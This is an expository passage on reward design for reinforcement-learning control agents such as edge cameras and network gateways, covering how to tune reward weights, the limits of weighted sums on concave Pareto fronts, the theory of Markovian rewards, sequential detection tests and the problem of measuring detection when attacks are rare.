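The grid world is much simpler than a network or a street, so its percentages do not apply directly to either. But the sensitivity to training settings matters when comparing control agents. If a team tunes the weights on one algorithm and then compares several under the same reward, the comparison favours the algorithm used for tuning. Jamshidi and colleagues gave the same reward to two agents that learn in different ways, and without an account of how they set the weights, readers cannot rule out this bias.

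### What it costs to tune one weight

The best records of weight tuning come from architecture search, in which a program designs neural networks. A reinforcement learning agent called the controller picks the type and size of each layer, and its reward combines the accuracy and latency of the finished network. The controller's problem is easier than a control agent's, because it works before deployment and its choices cannot delay later frames. Even so, researchers had trouble with a single weight for years. Three papers that Google researchers published between 2018 and 2022 cover most of that history.

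*MnasNet* (2018) multiplies accuracy by a power of latency:

reward = ACC × (LAT / T)^w,

where ACC is accuracy, LAT is latency and T is a target latency. The exponent w can take one value for networks that meet the target and another for those that miss it. In the main experiments, both values were −0.07.

The exponent came from an observation that doubling a network's latency usually raised its accuracy by about 5% of its value. The researchers wanted two such networks to earn about the same reward, so that one search would turn up good networks at several speeds. That requires

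1.05 × 2^w = 1, which gives w = −log(1.05) / log(2) ≈ −0.07.

Few published weights are justified so clearly, but this one makes the reward almost level along the line of best trade-offs, so small changes can move the highest point a long way. If doubling the latency raised accuracy by 6% on another device or with another set of layers, each doubling would increase the reward by about 1%, and the search would favour slow networks. With a 4% gain, each doubling would reduce the reward by about 1%, and the search would favour fast ones.

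The target T does not prevent this. When both exponents are equal, changing T multiplies every network's reward by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. In the published experiment, T was 75 milliseconds, and the three networks the researchers selected from the search took 78, 84 and 103 milliseconds.

That suited a team that wanted a choice of speeds, but Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, wanted the most accurate network at one fixed latency. To get close to that goal with the *MnasNet* reward, they had to run the search with seven exponents from −0.03 to −0.09, which took seven times as much computation. They had to tune the exponent again whenever they changed the set of possible layers or the search method. Even with the exponent fixed at −0.07, five identical searches returned networks with latencies from 74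 to 82 milliseconds and accuracies from 75.8% to 76.4%. The slower networks were generally more accurate, so part of the apparent difference in quality came from the difference in speed.

One remedy is to penalize only the networks that exceed the target. *MnasNet* also describes this version, and the deadline reward of AyE-Edge has a similar shape. Bender and colleagues found that this penalty can push the controller too far below the target. During training, the controller samples networks at random from a distribution that gradually narrows, so some samples near the target will exceed it. With a heavy penalty, the controller learned to sample networks with latencies of about 75 milliseconds when the target was about 85.

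Their own system, TuNAS, penalizes distance from the target in either direction:

reward = Q + β |LAT / T − 1|,

where Q is accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is negative. Penalizing a network for being too fast seems odd, but slower networks tend to be more accurate, so the best network within the limit is usually close to it.

This reward has a sharp peak at the target, which makes the exact weight less important. By the 5% rule, a network with an accuracy of 0.76 gains about 0.00055 in accuracy when its latency rises by 1%. The penalty for a 1% overshoot is 0.01 times the size of β, so overshooting lowers the reward once β is below about −0.055. The measurements fit this estimate fairly well. With a target of 84 milliseconds, the controller's average latency was 134 milliseconds at β = −0.01 and 104 at −0.02. It stayed between 83 and 84 milliseconds from β = −0.05 to −1, a twentyfold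 range.

The network that the search returned could still be several milliseconds faster than the average, and Bender and colleagues corrected this by raising the controller's learning rate during the search. With that change, the new reward gave an average latency of 84.1 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 79.5 and 3.3 for the old one. Accuracy was about the same, but the new reward controlled latency more closely and reduced tuning from seven searches to one.

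*TabNAS* (Yang, Bender and colleagues, 2022) tested both rewards on networks for tabular data, with a limit on the number of parameters instead of latency. Across many combinations of penalty weight and learning rate, fewer than 1% of trials with the *MnasNet* reward produced a network within 5% of the target size, compared with more than half of trials with the absolute-value reward. These percentages reflect how many of the settings tried work, so a team that already knew good settings would succeed more often with either reward.

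Meeting the size target did not guarantee a good network. On a large set of advertising data, the absolute-value reward repeatedly led to a network with layers of 64 and 96 units, although the best network, with layers of 144 and 24 units, was slightly smaller and made better predictions. In a larger search on the same data, only 3 of 338 combinations of settings led to the reference network that the researchers hoped to match.

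Yang and colleagues trace this failure to the way the controller learns, and illustrate it with a two-layer network. Each layer can have 2, 3 or 4 units, and the network can have at most 25 parameters. The best choice is 4 units followed by 2. The controller chooses the size of each layer independently, and starts by picking at random. When it picks 4 for the first layer, two of the three options for the second layer break the limit, so picking 4 usually brings a penalty, and the controller stops picking it before learning to combine it with 2. In this example, a weight of −2 led to a poorer network within the limit, and a weight of −1 led to a network that broke it. Yang and colleagues solved the problem by removing the penalty from the reward and discarding every network over the limit before the controller could learn from it.

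Later work adjusts the weight automatically. *You Only Search Once* (2022) introduced LightNAS, which learns the weight on latency during a single search. *Efficient Deep Learning Infrastructures for Embedded Computing Systems* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the weight rises while the predicted latency is above the target and falls while it is below, until the two match. The designer specifies a target latency and no longer has to guess the weight that will produce it. Hand-tuning remains difficult. *On Hardware-Aware Design and Optimization of Edge Intelligence* (2026) repeated a search under many fixed weights between 0 and 1, and describes the weight as quite challenging to tune, with several or many rounds needed to meet a given latency.

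The discussion so far covers one weight, but the gateway reward has six. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so a designer can fix one and tune the other five. Testing every combination of seven values for each of the five would take 7⁵, or 16,807, training runs.

### Checking a reward before training

A designer can detect some bad weights before training an agent by describing two outcomes, calculating the return for each, and checking whether the better outcome gets the higher return. Knox and colleagues did this for nine published driving rewards. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through the trip with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return.

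A second calculation shows how much risk a reward accepts. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If p is the share of drives that succeed, driving and staying parked are equally good when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6.

Under this reward, driving is better than parking as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. To make parking better whenever more than one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, the crash penalty would have to be about a million.

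Knox and colleagues converted the same break-even point into kilometres per crash for the nine rewards and compared the results with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States would score higher than one that stayed parked. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where crashes matter less. The estimates for human drivers are crude, but errors in them are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

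One practical argument for mild penalties is that an agent crashes often early in training, and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the weight can start low and rise to its true value as the agent improves, so that the final policy reflects the real trade-off. To do this, designers need to know the true value, which they can't get from a weight tuned only to get training started.

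The same arithmetic works for a gateway. Suppose the weights on the detection rate and the false-positive rate are equal, and 100 of 10,000 connections are attacks. Missing one more attack lowers the detection rate by 1/100, and blocking one more harmless connection raises the false-positive rate by 1/9,900. One missed attack therefore lowers the reward as much as 99 wrongly blocked connections. If only 10 connections are attacks, it lowers the reward as much as 999. Security staff can judge whether such a trade-off is acceptable much more easily than whether the two weights should be equal.

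Knox and colleagues also recommend checking a reward for outcomes that it omits or counts twice. The gateway reward would fail the second check because it penalizes energy and emissions separately.

Comparing two outcomes reveals a fault but gives no measure of how well a reward matches people's preferences overall. Muslimani and colleagues propose such a measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several recorded runs, or mixtures of runs with different probabilities, and the designer ranks the same items by their return. When there are no ties, the coefficient is

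(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The coefficient equals 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the driving example, add a fourth option, a car that succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

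The coefficient counts every reversed pair equally, so it can be fairly high despite a serious fault. Reversing the order of two almost identical runs lowers it as much as reversing the order of a parked car and a likely crash.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps designers by asking 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the grid world with food and water. Participants picked the reward that produced the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. The task was easier than real design because participants only had to choose between finished rewards, and because the "expert" ranking came from the known goal of the game. The owners of a camera or a gateway would have to produce that ranking themselves, and the study did not count the time this takes.

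### Learning the weights from preferences

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then gave participants the harder task of setting eight weights from scratch. The agent had to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners saw 15 of these pairs and tried to find weights that matched the researcher's choices. Six of them saw the coefficient after each change to the weights, and five did not.

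Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts in the first group and 20% in the second. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few participants, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. The coefficient hardly reduced the work, as participants changed their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

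The researchers therefore had a program fit the reward directly to the preferences. For each pair of runs, it subtracts the return of the other run from the return of the preferred one. It passes the difference through a function that levels off at −1 and 1, and training adjusts the reward to maximize the average result. Because the function levels off, one badly misjudged pair has a limited effect. Cross-entropy, the more common method, increases the penalty without limit as the error grows. In three simulated control tasks, agents trained on the new rewards did at least as well as agents trained on cross-entropy rewards. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the new rewards also produced more distinct driving styles.

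Muslimani and colleagues prove that errors in the labels leave the best reward unchanged, provided fewer than half the labels are wrong for each kind of pair. The proof applies in the limit where the levelling function becomes a sudden step from −1 to 1. A step has no slope for training to follow, so the program has to use a smoother version, which the proof does not cover. Evidence that the method tolerates errors in practice must therefore come from experiments.

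An operator could label the behavior of control agents in much the same way, for instance by comparing two records of how a gateway handled an attack, each listing the blocked users, delays and energy use. The operator would then not have to assign a numerical value to a joule. The records would need to include rare and severe attacks, because preferences about quiet days are little help in estimating how much energy the operator would use to avoid missing an attack.

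Inverse reward design addresses this dependence on the cases the designer had in mind. It treats the designer's weights as evidence of what they want, and infers which true goals could have led them to choose those weights. Weights tested only on mild attacks might fit several goals that differ on severe attacks. The method keeps all of those goals as possibilities, whereas ordinary training would use the weights as written. Booth and colleagues say their own results support this view, because many of the rewards their participants wrote worked in the easy layouts but failed in the hard ones.

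Many methods for learning rewards learn only the weights, so a person still has to decide which measures to include. Knox and colleagues add that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one. They suggest testing learned rewards with the same comparisons of outcomes used for rewards written by hand.

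## Trade-offs that no set of weights produces

Trial and error, swing weighting and learning from preferences all search for the right weights. They assume that some set of weights leads to the behaviour the designer wants, which is not always true. A camera with these three settings is a counterexample:

| Setting | Objects detected | Energy per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 60% | 1 joule |
| Middle | 75% | 6 joules |
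| Heavy | 95% | 10 joules |

Suppose the owner wants an agent to choose the middle setting because it seems the best compromise. The reward is the detection rate in percentage points minus w times the energy in joules. The middle setting detects 15 points more than the low-energy setting and uses 5 joules more, so it earns a higher reward only if w is below 3. The heavy setting detects 20 points more than the middle one and uses 4 joules more, so the middle setting earns more than the heavy one only if w is above 5. No weight meets both conditions. As w rises, the agent switches directly from the heavy setting to the low-energy one at w = 35/9, or about 3.89, where both earn 56.1 and the middle setting earns 51.7.

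Changing the units or rescaling the terms doesn't help, because it only changes the value of w. Multiplying the terms, as MnasNet does, doesn't help here either. If the reward is detection divided by a power of energy, the middle setting beats the low-energy one only when the exponent is below 0.12 and the high-energy one only when it is above 0.46, so no exponent makes it beat both.

### The shape of the Pareto front

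An option is on the Pareto front if no alternative improves one objective without worsening another. All three settings are on the front. VGG11, one of the drone classifiers, was not on the front for its group because ResNet18 beat it on both measures. A designer loses nothing when the weights rule out an option like VGG11, but ruling out the middle setting would remove a reasonable choice.

A graph with energy on the horizontal axis and detection on the vertical axis shows why. Points that earn the same reward lie on a straight line with slope w, since each extra joule must bring w more percentage points of detection. The option with the highest reward is the last one this line touches as it slides upward. A straight line from the low-energy setting to the high-energy one passes through 79.4% at 6 joules. The middle setting lies 4.4 percentage points below that line, in a dent in the front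 called a concave region. Whatever its slope, the sliding line therefore passes the middle setting before it reaches the better of the other two settings.

A dent appears when later joules improve detection more than earlier ones, here by 5 points each instead of 3. For the drone classifiers on the front, later joules added far less accuracy than earlier ones, which is why ResNet50 was the best choice over such a wide range of weights. Fixed overheads can cause dents. If a heavier model first has to wake a graphics processor, some of the extra energy doesn't improve detection.

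Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) brought this problem to the attention of reinforcement learning researchers in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. Scalarisation means merging several objectives into one number. The paper presented three test problems with known Pareto fronts and argued that systems should produce a set of policies that approximates the whole front. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* restates the 2008 result more exactly, saying that weighted sums cannot find deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same situation) whose expected returns lie in concave regions of the front.

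### Mixing the settings

An agent that may choose at random can do better than the middle setting. If it uses the heavy setting on 5/9 of frames and the cheap one on the rest, its averages are

energy: 5/9 × 10 + 4/9 × 1 = 6 joules,

detection: 5/9 × 95 + 4/9 × 60 = 79.4%.

This is 4.4 points more detection than the middle setting gives for the same energy. So if only averages matter, the middle setting is no longer on the Pareto front once mixing is possible.

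Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems with finitely many states and actions, an endless series of steps, and discounted rewards. They considered policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and proved that the combinations of returns these policies can achieve form a convex set. This means that every point on a straight line between two achievable combinations is also achievable. A convex set has no dents, so every point on its Pareto front maximises some weighted sum of the returns.

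Their example has two states, two actions in each, and two objectives. From the first state, the four deterministic policies have returns of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2). As with the middle camera setting, no weights select the policy with returns of (10, 2.5), even though no other deterministic policy is at least as good on both objectives. A policy that randomises in the first state can reach (10, 4.5), which is equal on the first objective and better on the second.

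Lu and colleagues present their theorem as correcting a belief held for more than a decade. However, the 2008 result still holds for deterministic policies, so the disagreement is about which policies a system may use. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) also limits its version of the theorem to policies that may randomise, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the question separately for each class of policies.

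Lu and colleagues point out that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies in practice, which may help explain why weighted sums often do poorly in experiments. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared several algorithms on problems with discrete actions and found that scalarisation often approximates the Pareto front badly.

A control agent can also mix settings without choosing between them at random. It could run the heavy setting on five of every nine frames if it observes its position in the cycle. It could do better by reserving the heavy setting for crowded frames, if those frames benefit most from it.

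### Average outcomes and individual outcomes

The 79.4% detection rate is an average of 95% on 5/9 of frames and 60% on the other 4/9. An owner who counts vehicles over a month may care only about the total and prefer the mixture, but an owner who needs at least 70% on every frame cannot use it. The same distinction applies to energy. The mixture suits a device whose battery must last until evening, but not one that overheats when a frame takes more than 6 joules.

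The two owners differ in whether they average the outcomes before or after valuing them. Let v(x) be the value of a detection rate x. Valuing the average gives v(79.4), while averaging the values gives

5/9 × v(95) + 4/9 × v(60).

The two are equal if v is a straight line, as it is in a weighted sum. If v is 1 for rates of at least 70% and 0 otherwise, the first is 1 and the second is 0.56. The middle setting scores 1 on both.

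It also matters how long the agent keeps each setting. Suppose a pedestrian is visible for two frames, and a miss on one frame doesn't make a miss on the other more likely under the same setting. The middle setting misses the pedestrian on both frames 0.25², or 6.3%, of the time. An agent that draws a new setting for each frame has a 20.6% chance of a miss on each, so it misses both 4.2% of the time. If the agent draws once a day and keeps the result, it misses both

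4/9 × 0.40² + 5/9 × 0.05² = 7.3%

of the time, which is worse than the middle setting. The two ways of mixing have the same average energy and the same average detection per frame, so they earn the same average reward under every energy weight. Yet one misses about 70% more pedestrians than the other.

### Why the right price does not enforce a budget

If the owner accepts mixing and has an average budget of 6 joules per frame, the best policy uses the heavy setting 5/9 of the time. This mixture maximises the reward only when w is 35/9, so that is the correct weight on energy for this budget.

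But at that weight, the agent earns the same reward, 56.1, whether it always uses the low-energy setting, always uses the high-energy one or mixes the two. Nothing in the reward favours using the high-energy setting on 5/9 of frames over any other share. A deterministic agent will settle on one of the extremes, either using 1 joule per frame and leaving most of the budget unused, or using 10 and exceeding the budget by two thirds. Changing w slightly doesn't help, because the high-energy setting earns more at 3.88 and the low-energy one earns more at 3.90.

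Lu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general. Almost all weights lead to deterministic policies at the corners of the front. The weights that allow policies in between are too exact to pick in practice, and an algorithm given them would still return an arbitrary one of the tied policies.

Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomness to the reward, equal to α times the entropy of the policy's choices, which measures how evenly the policy spreads them over the available actions. If each frame is a separate decision, the best policy then picks each setting with probability proportional to e^(reward/α). With α = 1 in the camera example, raising w from 3.8 to 4 lowers the share of frames on the heavy setting from 69% to 27%, and average energy from about 7.2 to 3.4 joules. Without the bonus, energy would jump from 10 joules to 1 somewhere in that range.

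CAPQL, an algorithm with this bonus, learned faster and performed better than earlier weighted-sum methods in tests on four simulated robots. Performance fell when α was too large, because the agent then maximised an objective too far from the original reward. The designer also still has to find the weight that produces 6 joules. Methods that train under an explicit constraint adjust the weight automatically.

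### Goals that are not sums over steps

Even a policy that can mix settings maximises an average of step-by-step scores, and some goals are not such averages. One is high precision over a month. A gateway's first false alarm lowers its precision from 100% to 90% if it follows nine correct alarms, but only to 99.9% if it follows 999. A fixed penalty per false alarm can't match both effects. Minimising the longest delay in a month poses a similar problem. A delay of 800 milliseconds raises the maximum if every earlier delay that month was shorter, but changes nothing if there has already been one of 900.

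Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that combine several returns. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. They prove that one such reward can rank all policies in the same order as the goal only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the returns. Precision calculated from expected totals is a ratio, so in general no single Markovian reward can reproduce its ranking of policies.

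Their theorem also shows that, apart from degenerate cases, such a reward cannot express three more familiar goals: following a strict order of priority among objectives, maximising whichever objective is doing worst, and maximising one objective once another has reached a minimum level. A camera owner who wants at least 70% detection, and then as little energy use as possible, has a goal of the last kind. Among the three fixed settings, this owner would rank the middle one first, the heavy one second and the light one last, an order that no energy weight produces.

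Part of the reason is that, for any Markovian reward, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. But an agent trying to keep two totals balanced may need to know which one is behind, which depends on what it has already collected.

A second theorem concerns risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious owner may prefer the certain 5. Economists model such caution by applying a curved function to the total, so that each additional unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward produces this curved version of the original return across all possible histories. If a reward ranks those histories in the same order, its return is the original return rescaled and shifted.

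Both theorems require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly as well as favor the best one. If only the best policy has to be right, a suitable reward exists for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. For example, the camera's owner could give the agent one point each time it uses the middle setting. Skalse and Abate consider the weaker requirement inadequate because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. A designer who writes a reward this way must also already know the best policy, which removes most of the reason to train an agent.

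The theorems also assume a fixed set of states, and designers can often avoid their limits by adding memory to the state. If the state includes the longest delay so far, the reward can subtract the amount by which each new record exceeds the old one. Without discounting, these penalties add up to the longest delay of the month. If the state includes the numbers of correct and false alarms, the reward on the last day can equal the month's precision. Learning is then likely to be slow, because the agent gets only one reward a month. The agent also still maximises an average over months, so good months can make up for a very bad one.

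### The debate over scalar rewards

These limits are central to a wider dispute about artificial intelligence. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. In "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote them as claiming that such a number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk.

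Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, although they accept that it is enough for certain abilities, such as imitation. They recommend a separate reward for each objective. Their reasons include the argument from concave regions and the point that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. They also argue that a scalar reward is the special case of a list of rewards with only one entry. In an example close to the work of a control agent, they weigh the effort of gathering information against the harm of misperceiving something, and see no reason to expect the trade-off between the two to be constant.

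The theorem of Lu and colleagues weakens the argument from concave regions when policies may randomise and only averages matter. Defenders of scalar rewards have a harder time dismissing the arguments from priorities and attitudes to risk, although adding memory to the state deals with some cases. For control agents, the most practical argument of Vamplew and colleagues may be the one about changing preferences. An agent that has observed detection, delay and energy separately can learn policies for many possible weights and switch between them when a battery runs low, which it could not do if it had received only the total.

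### When a weighted sum is the right objective

In two classical detection problems, minimising a weighted sum of errors and delay is exactly the right thing to do. One is the sequential test of the statistician Abraham Wald, in which an observer has to decide between two explanations for a stream of data, such as normal traffic and an attack. After each observation, the observer can choose either explanation or wait for more data. As *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) explains, each observation has a cost on the same scale as the losses from a wrong decision. The average total cost is

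The expected total loss is (loss per observation × average number of observations) + (loss from a false alarm × its probability) + (loss from a miss × its probability).

The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under an attack divided by their probability under normal traffic. It stops when the ratio reaches either an upper or a lower limit. Suppose each observation is either suspicious or reassuring, and suspicious ones make up 2/3 of observations during an attack and 1/3 otherwise. Each suspicious observation then doubles the ratio, and each reassuring one halves it. With limits of 1/32 and 32, the test is wrong 3.0% of the time, whether or not there is an attack, and needs 14.1 observations on average. A test with a fixed number of observations needs 23 to bring both error rates below 5%.

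Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whichever explanation is true. According to *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), the theorem rests in general on a Bayesian argument that uses the weighted sum. For any prior probability of an attack, there are losses for errors and observations that give Wald's test the lowest average total loss. Another test with error rates no higher has no greater average loss from errors, so it must use at least as many observations on average. Because this is true for every prior probability, it is true under each explanation separately.

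The other problem is quickest detection, which Shiryaev studied in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (1963). The distribution of the data changes at an unknown time, for example when an attack begins, and the observer must raise an alarm soon after the change but not before it. In *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Veeravalli and Banerjee state the goal as minimizing the average delay while keeping the probability of a false alarm at or below α. The solution is to update, after each observation, the probability that the change has already happened, and to raise the alarm when that probability passes a threshold. A threshold of 1 − α always meets the false-alarm limit, though it can be stricter than necessary.

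The proof replaces the limit with a price λ and minimises

average delay + λ × probability of a false alarm.

If some threshold meets the limit exactly, there is a λ for which this weighted sum has the same solution as the original problem. The energy weight in the camera example could not do this because the trade-off there has a different shape. In one simulation by Veeravalli and Banerjee, cutting false alarms from 0.56% to 0.056% raised the average delay from 13.9 to 18.6 steps. Their approximation for rare false alarms predicts a similar increase for every further tenfold cut. Each cut removes fewer false alarms than the last but adds about the same delay, so the front is convex, and raising λ tenfold reduces false alarms roughly tenfold.

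The condition that some threshold meets the limit exactly can fail when the data take only a few values. In the example with doubling and halving, thresholds of 1/16 and 16 give an error rate of 5.9%, and the next symmetric pair gives 3.0%. An observer could still reach exactly 5% by choosing at random between these two tests.

These results assume that the observations are independent and that their distributions under both conditions are known. Shiryaev's problem also assumes that the chance of a change at each step is constant and known. For dependent observations, Veeravalli and Banerjee report only that the method approaches the optimum as the permitted false-alarm probability goes to zero. If the time of the change isn't random, researchers minimise a worst-case delay instead, and a different procedure, CuSum, is optimal.

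A weighted sum also assumes that each step of delay carries the same penalty. Liang (2026), in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, notes that real delay penalties are often nonlinear, and lists intrusion detection among the applications. If an attacker needs ten seconds to copy a database, the tenth second of delay does far more damage than the twentieth. Liang handles such penalties by adding a memory of the penalty to the state, and proves that a higher delay penalty never leads to a later alarm.

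The observer in both problems decides when to stop and, in Wald's test, which explanation to accept, but neither decision affects the data. A gateway agent that blocks traffic changes what it observes next, faces attackers who can adapt, and rarely knows the distribution of their traffic. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012) is somewhat closer to the agent's task because it lets the observer skip observations. The objective is to minimise the worst-case average delay, with separate limits on false alarms and on the cost of observations before the change.

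## Rewarding detection when the truth is unknown or attacks are rare

The classical tests assign a penalty to every false alarm, miss and step of delay. Training a control agent on these penalties requires counting its errors, but in live use nobody knows the true answers. Attacks are also rare, which makes accuracy a poor reward even when the answers are known.

### Base rates

Suppose a gateway divides its day into 10,000 time windows, 100 of which contain attacks. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so it catches 95 attacks, misses 5 and raises 198 false alarms. It classifies 9,797 windows correctly, or 97.97%. With the detector off, the gateway treats every window as harmless and is right 99% of the time. A reward based on accuracy therefore favours leaving the detector off, and an energy penalty widens the gap because only a running detector incurs it.

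Running the detector corrects 95 verdicts and makes 198 correct ones wrong. Running it improves accuracy only if more than half of its alarms are real, and here about a third are. At 95% recall, meeting that condition would require a false-positive rate below 0.96%, or below 0.0095% if only one window in 10,000 contained an attack.

Few detectors come close to that. In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection needs a very low false-positive rate because harmless traffic vastly outnumbers attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that most machine-learning detectors still have false-positive rates around one in 100, with rare exceptions near one in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which studies how to detect attackers who misuse a computer's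 own tools, reports far more false positives in practice than its researchers expected and attributes them to the base rate.

A detector can also have high accuracy and still fail completely on one kind of attack. *Dueling Deep Q-Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Luna, Niure Kandel and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 99.68% on about 2.18 million network flows. Recall on the 173 web attacks among them was zero, which lowers accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. The researchers left these attacks out of their analysis because there were so few. Their neural network also has five outputs for six classes, so it may have been unable to predict the sixth.

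Averages over classes don't necessarily help. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection System* (2024) reports 99% accuracy and 99% weighted recall, although it gives the figure for its weakest classes only as above 50%. Weighted recall counts each class in proportion to its size, so it equals accuracy and the second figure adds no information.

### Recall, weighted errors and F1

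The table compares three behaviours in the example with 100 attacks in 10,000 windows. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless windows that the system passes.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the detector | 97.97% | 95% | 96.5% | 0.48 |
| Flag nothing | 99% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Flag everything | 1% | 100% | 50% | 0.02 |

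Rewarding recall alone favours flagging everything. If the agent can raise an alarm without running the detector, flagging everything also uses the least energy, so it maximises a reward of recall minus energy.

Class-weighted costs set separate penalties for a miss and a false alarm. In the example, running the detector is better than switching it off if the ratio of the miss penalty to the false-alarm penalty is above 2.1, and better than flagging everything if the ratio is below 1,940. Balanced accuracy sets the ratio at 99, well inside that range. But the range depends on the base rate. If attacks fall to one window in 10,000, running the detector prevents about one miss per 10,000 windows and still causes 200 false alarms, so the ratio must be at least 211 to justify running it. If the ratio stays at 99, the agent should now switch the detector off. That is right if 99 reflects the real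 damage, but it is an unintended result if the designer copied the ratio from the class sizes.

*DRL-GAN* (2023) considers a milder penalty for false alarms because they are usually safer than missed attacks. It sensibly rejects unequal penalties and keeps this one at −1 because naming the wrong type of attack would send staff to the wrong problem. A separate penalty for each pair of true and reported class would have met both concerns, but would have required choosing many more values.

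Other terms in a reward can weaken the effect of class weights. Luna and colleagues multiply each reward by a severity weight for the true class, then add a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the number of consecutive correct answers. If the logarithm is natural, the bonus reaches its limit of 2 points after about 55 correct answers. Any mistake then resets the bonus and loses more than 20 points of later bonuses, whatever the class. As a result, a mistake made with full confidence loses only about 1.3 times as many points when the class is five times as severe.

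F1 ranks the three behaviours sensibly, but like precision, it is a ratio of totals and cannot be split into fixed rewards per step. Designers can compute it over batches instead, but a batch of 50 windows has a 61% chance of containing no attacks. F1 is then zero whether the agent raises one false alarm or 50, and software often returns zero when the agent correctly raises none, so the agent learns nothing from most batches. F1 also depends on the base rate. If the number of attacks falls from 100 to 10, the same detector's score drops from 0.48 to 0.09.

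*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a measure that takes the base rate into account. It is the share of the uncertainty about attacks that the alarms remove. In the example, the detector scores 0.59, and flagging nothing or everything scores zero. The measure is flawed as a reward because a detector that flagged exactly the harmless windows would score a perfect 1, since the absence of an alarm would identify every attack. The survey also covers measures based on operating costs and the damage from misses, and notes that these may require an estimate of an unknown base rate.

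### Confidence as a substitute for accuracy

All of these measures need labels. Without them, designers often reward the detector's confidence instead. *Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Weakly-Supervised Detection in Images* (2014) describes an early agent that looked at a picture one part at a time. Its reward was based on its final confidence, minus a penalty for each look, but a label for the whole picture determined whether high confidence was correct. Without such a label, the agent earns as much for being confident and wrong as for being confident and right.

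*EdgeMLBalancer* (Matathammal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) switches between four detectors on a phone that watches traffic. It uses the mean confidence over the detected objects as its measure of accuracy. Three vehicles detected with scores of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.90 give a mean of 0.83, whether the street holds three vehicles or ten. Detecting a fourth vehicle at 0.50 lowers the mean to 0.75, even though detection has improved. Summing the scores instead would reward false detections, because every extra box raises the total even if it contains no vehicle.

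Their selection rule also appears to have the wrong sign. Each model's score is

processor use × (1 − average confidence / current confidence),

and, apart from occasional random choices, the system picks the model with the lowest score. In the paper's example, processor use is 13%, average confidence is 55.94% and current confidence is 54.42%, which gives −0.36. If current confidence had risen to 60%, the score would be +0.88. As published, the rule prefers a model whose confidence has just fallen. The system uses a simple selection rule and not a trained policy, but a reward with the same formula would teach the same preference.

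Oberauner (2025), in *Dynamic Power Management for Edge AI*, trained an agent for a solar-powered camera. Every ten simulated minutes, the agent picks one of two detectors and one of three resolutions to keep mean confidence above 0.6. The mean covers only detections that score above 0.25, so a missed object does not lower it. The confidence data came from COCO, a public collection of pictures with labelled objects, so Oberauner could also have measured recall.

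While the battery has charge, the reward adds the square of the gap between confidence and 0.6, or subtracts it if confidence is below 0.6. It also subtracts any power used that the sun does not supply, as a share of the solar panel's 20-watt maximum. The weights on both terms depend on the available energy.

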